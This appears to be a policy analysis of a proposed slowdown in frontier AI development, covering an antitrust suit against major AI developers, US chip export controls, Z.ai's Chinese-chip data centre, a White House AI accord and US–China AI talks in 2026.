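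Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when the other leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs must prove an actual agreement, and public statements of support are weak evidence of one, especially as Altman and Musk did not endorse the full plan. A signed agreement to cap training compute would be much stronger evidence.

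The companies could more safely lobby together for a legal cap. US law generally lets rivals do this, and a company that obeys such a cap has not made an agreement with anyone. But the companies cannot jointly stop work to pressure the government. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees.

Safety conditions in a contract between a supplier and a customer carry less legal risk, because the two are not rivals in that deal. But if Nvidia persuaded several developers to accept the same limit, and each accepted because the others did, a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement among the developers. The FTC won a similar case against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had organised an agreement among toy makers to withhold products from discount stores.

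### Developers outside the agreement

An American agreement to slow down might not reach Z.ai, a Chinese developer on a US trade blacklist. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a July report that the company had finished a one-gigawatt site filled only with Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If the report is accurate, neither Nvidia nor an American lender could slow Z.ai down by refusing to deal with it.

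The site may provide less computing power than its size suggests. Z.ai reportedly runs several clusters of 10,000 chips. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, one cluster draws 20 megawatts and five draw a tenth of a gigawatt. How much computing a gigawatt supports also depends on the chips' efficiency. If Z.ai's chips did a third as much work per watt as Nvidia's newest GPUs, called Rubin, the full site would match about 330 megawatts of Rubin GPUs. Both the 2 kilowatts per chip and the one-third efficiency are assumptions, since the report does not give the chips' performance.

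China's chip supply may therefore limit its developers more than a lack of buildings does. US export controls cover advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory as well as accelerators, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to produce good substitutes. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimates that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". He also says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence. That might mean they have enough domestic chips, or that Beijing wants them to do without American ones. Bessent was defending US policy, so his estimate needs independent support.

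Washington tightened the limit on 16 November. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad.

American companies might be able to slow down for a while even if Chinese developers did not. If the Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their pace while the American companies moved at half speed, they would take a year to catch up. It would take longer if they depend on copying the leaders, because there would be less to copy. The American companies could also agree to end their limits if an outsider came too close. They would have some warning because anyone can test an open-weight model, but they could miss models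 that a developer kept secret.

On this evidence, Z.ai is a good reason to doubt a long or severe slowdown by American companies alone, but not to reject a delay of a few months.

### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

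The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or test method. The accord's published commitments do not mention chips, limits on compute or the pace of development. Nvidia signed, which could make it easier to discuss chip supply later, but Broadcom, AMD, TSMC and the memory makers did not.

Anything firmer will probably have to wait for the government's next review. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by early February 2027.

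The United States and China have agreed on even less about compute. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at their first formal AI talks, in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time, says that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Later in 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

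In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

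None of these agreements is known to limit chips or compute. Chips are mainly a source of grievance between the United States and China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule of 16 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes left after the summit. These disputes make it harder to use chips to set a common pace. The controls that keep Chinese developers behind give American companies more room to slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to regard any compute limit as another attempt to hold China back. *China Daily*, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared the companies' proposed slowdown to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list.

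VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US and China can manage for now. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for passing on a warning. A joint limit on compute would require much more intrusive checks. Trump ruled one out at the Shenzhen summit, where he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).
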